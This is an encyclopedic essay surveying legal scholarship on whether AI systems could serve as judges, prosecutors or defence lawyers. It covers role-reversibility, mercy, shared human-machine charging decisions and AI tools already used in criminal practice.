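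Role-reversibility plausibly helps judges to be merciful, because someone who could have been the defendant has a reason to see how an ordinary person came to do wrong. But it doesn't seem to be necessary for mercy, and the ancient sources don't all support the link. Seneca wrote his essay on mercy for the emperor Nero, and described mercy as leniency that a superior shows to an inferior. Nero was an absolute monarch, so he fails the test of role-reversibility. Royal pardons are also a familiar form of mercy.

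Not everyone agrees that mercy belongs in criminal justice. Tasioulas, who defends it, notes that Kant thought mercy towards offenders was almost always a grave injustice, and that Bentham and Hegel were broadly sceptical. *Mercy in Context* (Gray, 2024) lists modern critics and defenders. Among the critics, Jeffrie Murphy calls mercy a vice that comes from dangerous sentimentality, and Dan Markel argues that it undermines reciprocity and fair dealing. Markel's criticism bears most directly on the essay because Henderson and Brennan-Marquez base their case for mercy on reciprocity, so they need to explain why one defendant should receive leniency that another, equally guilty, does not.

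In a lecture on 11 February 2026 marking his appointment to a named professorship at the University of Connecticut, Brennan-Marquez gave a reason why a machine couldn't be merciful. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, he distinguished justice, which is about what people deserve, from mercy, which is by definition undeserved and which legal rules can't fully explain. Suppose a programmer tells a sentencing machine to halve the sentence of any first offender who is caring for a sick parent. Every offender who fits the description now has a claim to the reduction, so the machine is following a more lenient rule rather than showing mercy.

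This argument works well against a machine that follows written rules, but less well against one that learns from thousands of past cases, since its programmers may not be able to state any rule that it follows. Such a machine could give leniency that no rule required. Denying that this was mercy would require a claim about the giver, such as that mercy must come from someone who could have needed it. But that claim assumes role-reversibility, and mercy was supposed to be a reason for accepting role-reversibility.

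The lecture's conclusion was also more cautious than the essay's. According to the law school's summary, mercy will be "far harder to automate" than the rest of judging, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is impossible in principle. Brennan-Marquez gave the lecture alone, so it doesn't indicate whether Henderson has changed his mind.

The essay's abstract doesn't mention Ebrahimi Afrouzi, but its argument answers half of his objection. If mercy is one of the ends that role-reversibility serves, and no machine can be merciful, then AI judges can't achieve all of those ends in some other way. The argument also strengthens the other half of his objection, that role-reversibility should be defended by its effects, because helping judges to be merciful is one of those effects. The authors still describe their reason for human judgment as deontic, meaning that it holds whatever the consequences,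 but the mercy argument doesn't show that.

The essay is also hard to reconcile with the 2019 article. Under the 2019 article, robots could become judges once they could be defendants. But if mercy is central to a humane legal system and no machine can ever show it, a robot judge would still lack something essential even then. The two papers could both be right if "automate" is read narrowly, so that a robot with something to lose counts as an agent making its own choices, and its mercy is no more automated than a person's. But the claim that mercy can't be automated would then rule out very little, because it would apply only to machines that had already failed the 2019 test.

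### The debate in 2026

The world of 2049 remains hypothetical. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) finds no country in which AI has replaced human judges. Estonia, which press reports often credit with a "robot judge", officially denied that it was building one.

Recent writers have reached conclusions similar to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's by other routes. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, doesn't cite them, but she also thinks a judge must be open to being affected. She means that the judge can be moved by the person in the courtroom, whereas they mean that the judge is subject to the same law and punishment. A compassionate monarch would meet van Grunsven's condition despite never being able to take the defendant's place.

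She acknowledges that human judges can see people very poorly. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, but in its first ten years employers won 92 per cent of the court cases. She still doubts that machines would do better, because a system trained on old rulings tends to repeat them, while human judges change their minds as they age and younger ones eventually replace them. She would let AI check judges for bias, as long as people made the decisions. Her objection is more practical than role-reversibility, and better machines might overcome parts of it.

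Meliniotis, who writes about construction disputes in England, comes closer to the 2019 argument. He assumes that machines will become more accurate than many human decision-makers, but argues that the state still shouldn't enforce a machine's ruling unless a responsible person adopts it as their own. Requiring someone to answer for the ruling is less demanding than requiring a decision-maker who could change places with the parties.

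He is more worried about people and machines deciding together. The American Arbitration Association offers an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes argued entirely on paper. It summarises each side's case, weighs the evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. Meliniotis expects that people in this position will gradually go from writing decisions to editing them, or just publishing them, because the machine's summary has already determined which facts look important.

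The same arrangement in a criminal court would expose a gap in role-reversibility. The trial would appear to pass the test because the human judge who signed the machine's draft could have been the defendant, even if the judge had merely approved the draft and the machine had done most of the judging.

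## Robot prosecutors, robot defence lawyers and present-day algorithms

In his sole-authored essay *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?*, Henderson (2019) asks whether prosecutors and defence lawyers have to be human. He tentatively concludes that defence lawyers don't. He sees a reason to keep human prosecutors, but thinks large enough gains from automation might outweigh it.

The robots in the essay have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Henderson defines as machine intelligence at least equal to a human's in every area of thought. Nobody knows how engineers might build such a machine, so he thinks guessing at its limits is a mistake. He instead starts with what human lawyers do and asks whether any part of the job has intrinsic value when a human does it.

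### Machine consciousness

Henderson assumes that a machine would count as AGI only if it had whatever consciousness humans have, whether that is an illusion or something more. He leans towards materialism, the view that minds are wholly physical, and is cautiously optimistic that machines will meet this standard.

Davis (2019), another contributor to the same symposium, was less sure. In *Artificial Wisdom?*, he suggests that legal practice requires moral judgment, that moral judgment requires a first-person point of view, and that machines may never have one. He draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, for whom a judge choosing between two readings of a statute asks how well each fits existing law and which is morally better. A machine might assess fit better than any judge and still have nothing to contribute on the moral question.

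Henderson replies that a machine without subjective experience would not yet match humans at philosophy, so it would not be AGI. This reply keeps the essay consistent but doesn't refute Davis. If Davis is right, AGI in Henderson's sense will never exist, and courts will still have to decide what work to give a very capable machine that lacks consciousness.

Davis's argument gives some independent support to the contrast between robot prosecutors and robot defence lawyers. He accepts that machines can pursue ends people give them and doubts only that they can choose ultimate ends. A defence lawyer mostly pursues the client's ends, while a prosecutor has to decide what justice requires.

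### Markovic's objections

The law professor Milan Markovic argued in 2018 that intelligent machines shouldn't replace lawyers, and that most people prefer to deal with other people. Henderson answers that this preference hasn't slowed online shopping or banking, and that he would happily pay never to see a human dentist again. But banking habits are weak evidence of what defendants want, because checking a balance is very different from facing prison.

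Markovic also asked whom a client could sue when a robot lawyer made a mistake. Henderson points out that driverless cars raise the same question and that few people would ban them for that reason. The objection is weaker still in criminal cases, because convicted clients who sue a human lawyer typically have to prove both that a competent lawyer would have won and that they were innocent, and very few succeed.

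Other objections concerned ability. Markovic thought robot lawyers would struggle to help clients work out what they want, to resist unethical requests or to explain themselves. Henderson accepts that these criticisms apply to 2019 technology but sees no argument that they would apply to AGI, which is hard to dispute given his definition of AGI. Markovic also warned that robots would flood the courts with bad claims. That objection is stronger, because even good claims take up a judge's time, and a cheap, tireless lawyer would file more of them.

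Markovic adds that prosecutors must ensure the accused are treated fairly as well as seek convictions. Henderson replies that human prosecutors often fail to ensure fair treatment, and that nobody can presume a machine would do worse. He thinks Markovic prefers human decisions because they are human rather than because they are better.

### Why a defence lawyer need not be human

Henderson takes his model of the defence lawyer from Henry Brougham, who represented Queen Caroline in 1820 and said that an advocate knows only one person in the world, the client. The US Supreme Court has said that a defence lawyer serves the public by advancing the client's undivided interest. The lawyer must stay within the law, and the defendant makes several of the key decisions. Because the lawyer doesn't judge anyone on the public's behalf, Henderson sees no reason in democratic theory why the lawyer must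 be human.

AGI could bring large gains by giving every defendant a competent lawyer at every stage. Henderson cites a newspaper report about a public defender with 194 felony cases. The Supreme Court has also never held that defendants have a right to an appointed lawyer at the bail hearing itself, so some face it alone.

A judge or jury prejudiced against robot defence lawyers might treat their clients worse. In that case, Henderson would let defendants choose between a robot and a human lawyer, or keep human lawyers with machine help until the prejudice faded.

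In 1999 the federal judge Richard Posner suggested that a bare-bones defence might be best for poor defendants, because better lawyers would either free more guilty people or force society to spend much more on prosecution. Henderson is appalled by the suggestion. Cheap machines would make good defence affordable, but if only the defence improved, there would still be pressure to spend more on prosecution, and prosecutors would soon want machines too.

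### Why a prosecutor might have to be

Prosecutors have the vaguer duty to do justice. Robert Jackson, then US Attorney General, said in 1940 that they must pick their cases, because no prosecutor can even investigate every complaint. He also warned that, with so many crimes on the books, a prosecutor has a fair chance of finding some technical violation by almost anyone. Congress has since added about 500 crimes a decade.

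The law does little to control these choices. A prosecutor needs probable cause and may not select defendants by race or religion, but courts defer heavily to charging decisions and hardly review declinations (decisions not to charge) at all. Henderson therefore regards the prosecutor as a preliminary judge and jury. He and Brennan-Marquez argue that people should be judged only by those who could have been in their place. If so, the same condition should apply to the decision to charge.

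A human judge or jury can still acquit the defendant later. Henderson answers that people need protection from the prosecution itself, since even an arrest can ruin a life. He still counts the later human decision as one reason the gains from robot prosecutors might outweigh the loss. These positions are compatible if a later trial reduces the loss without removing it. But most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so the prosecutor's judgment often matters more than any jury's.

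### Two ways to share the charging decision

Henderson suggests that a human and a machine might both consider every case. He raises the options of requiring approval from both before a prosecution, or from the human alone. The following table compares these options over 100 cases, using invented numbers.

| Human's view | Machine's view | Cases | If both must agree | If the human decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
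| Charge | Charge | 40 | Prosecution | Prosecution |
| Charge | Decline | 20 | No prosecution | Prosecution, perhaps with written reasons |
| Decline | Charge | 10 | No prosecution, perhaps with written reasons | No prosecution, perhaps with written reasons |
| Decline | Decline | 30 | No prosecution | No prosecution |

Requiring the human and the machine to agree gives 40 prosecutions, and leaving the choice to the human gives 60. Henderson calls the second option "a form of logical or". A strict "or" would give 70, because it would add 10 prosecutions that only the machine approved, which neither of his options allows.

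Both options therefore protect defendants from prosecution by a machine alone. They differ in who can be lenient. If the human and the machine must agree, the machine blocks 20 prosecutions that the human wants. This could stop some misguided cases, but a victim in one of the others might reasonably object that a machine made the final decision.

Henderson also asks, without answering, whether prosecutors should publish written reasons when they disagree with the machine. If the human decides, such a rule could require reasons for the 20 cases that prosecutors charge against the machine's recommendation, the 10 they decline against it, or both. If the prosecutor and the machine must both agree to charge, the 20 cases never go ahead, so the prosecutor would have only the 10 declinations to explain.

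He wants these reasons partly because the public knows almost nothing about declinations. But they would explain only 10 of the 40 declinations that occur when the human decides, leaving out the 30 where human and machine agree. If the machine had learned the office's biases from its past decisions, nobody would have to justify the results. A busy prosecutor could also avoid writing reasons by agreeing with the machine.

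Henderson also raises the possibility of showing the judge or jury the reasons for a charge that the machine recommended against. If jurors who knew about the system were shown no such reasons, they could infer that the machine had recommended prosecution and might treat that as evidence of guilt.

### Rules for tools already in use

Henderson has also advised on much simpler tools, such as programs that estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. In *A Few Criminal Justice Big Data Rules* (2018), he proposes ten tentative rules. The first is to start with a problem in criminal justice and then look for technology that might help. He takes this rule from a 1967 report by a presidential commission whose members included Lewis Powell, who later wrote *Miller*. The commission had considered putting a radio transmitter in every car, which would have cut theft drastically but subjected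 drivers to constant surveillance. Henderson similarly wants officials to weigh a tool's effects on accuracy, fairness, limited government and efficiency before they adopt it.

The tool must also rest on tested science. Courts relied for decades on folklore about arson and bite marks, so Henderson wants them to work with data scientists independent of the vendor. Cybercheck, a program that is supposed to link people's online traces to crime scenes, illustrates the danger. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United States of America* (2025), its founder testified in an Ohio homicide trial that its conclusions were 98.2 per cent accurate but gave no source for the figure. Investigators have used Cybercheck in nearly 8,000 cases.

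Another rule is that a human should make the final decision. Henderson appeals to an intuition that human judgment matters to "our humanity". He doesn't claim that humans decide more accurately, and suspects that they often decide appallingly. The article on role-reversibility, published the next year, argued for the intuition about human judgment.

Henderson distinguishes between algorithms that companies keep secret and those that nobody can explain. Wisconsin judges may consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, although its developer won't disclose how it weighs the factors. Henderson thinks a state should refuse to do business on those terms. But he would accept a machine-learned formula too complex to explain if independent experts could inspect the underlying code and test the formula for accuracy and bias.

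This is a sensible distinction, but it weakens the rule about human decisions. Testing can show how often a tool is wrong across thousands of people without showing whether it is wrong about a particular defendant. A judge who can't tell why a score is high has little basis for overruling it. The law professor Andrew Selbst, whom Henderson cites, would limit people to a "sanity check" anyway, partly because their interference often makes good predictions worse.

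Several rules concern who controls the technology. Henderson wants public notice and comment before any major change, with most decisions left to the states. He thinks governments should make vendors give up free-speech claims that would let them hide their algorithms. He also wants limits on how police use data they have lawfully collected, which his 2017 draft did not include.

Henderson says that if companies already use data in a certain way, anyone who wants to stop the government from doing the same should have to justify the restriction. This fits awkwardly with his criticism of the third-party doctrine, because he has long argued that giving information to a bank doesn't mean giving it to the police. He does allow for special reasons to limit only the government. Its power to imprison people is an obvious one, and it would apply to much of criminal justice.

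### Comparing machines with people

Henderson's *When Machines Can Be Judge, Jury, and Executioner* (2022) reviews the book of the same name by Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge. He shares Forrest's dislike of secret algorithms but asks critics to compare algorithms with existing courts rather than ideal ones. He quotes Ohio Supreme Court Justice Michael Donnelly, who thinks some sentences depend more on the judge's inclinations than on the law. Henderson adds that human reasoning is also opaque and that people routinely deceive.

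This standard applies even to tools that fail badly. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes a program that made 23,631 predictions about where and when crimes would occur in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 were right. That is a terrible record, but a fair comparison also requires knowing how often officers would have been right about equally small areas and short periods. The standard also applies to vendors, who can't show that a program improves on human judgment without measuring that judgment.

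Henderson also wants people to say precisely what they mean by artificial intelligence. A calculator and a truly intelligent machine raise different questions, and a debate about autonomous weapons won't settle whether a judge should use a formula to estimate how likely a defendant is to appear for trial. In 2022 he thought most algorithms in criminal justice were intelligent only in the crudest sense, and that nobody had come close to building a truly intelligent machine.

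It is unclear whether he still thinks so. Web and news searches found no public statement by him on AI from 2024 to 2026. Profiles from UC Davis and the Cato Institute mention his committee work on generative AI but don't name the committee.

### AI in criminal practice in 2025 and 2026

In 2019 Henderson reported that many people expected AGI in somewhere between a few decades and a century. In a newspaper article, *Can a robot be a successful district attorney?*, Henderson (2019) wrote that AI legal research "hardly seems impressive". Machines that fall short of AGI have since taken on parts of the work. Police in several cities use Draft One, which turns body-camera audio into a draft report for an officer to edit and approve. Prosecutors use AI to manage evidence and support charging decisions, according to Wroblewski (2026) in *AI in Criminal Justice*. The Oxford Institute of Technology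 and Justice finds defence lawyers using it to search body-camera footage, research the law and argue for shorter sentences, though courts have punished many lawyers for citing cases that AI had invented. An article in the American Bar Association's criminal justice magazine (2026) treats the use of AI as already settled by practice and considers only how to use it responsibly. The police reports matter most for Henderson's argument because a human prosecutor may still make every charging decision, as his options require, but base it on an account that a machine drafted. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, warns that these reports directly influence charging, detention and plea bargains, especially in minor cases with little further investigation.
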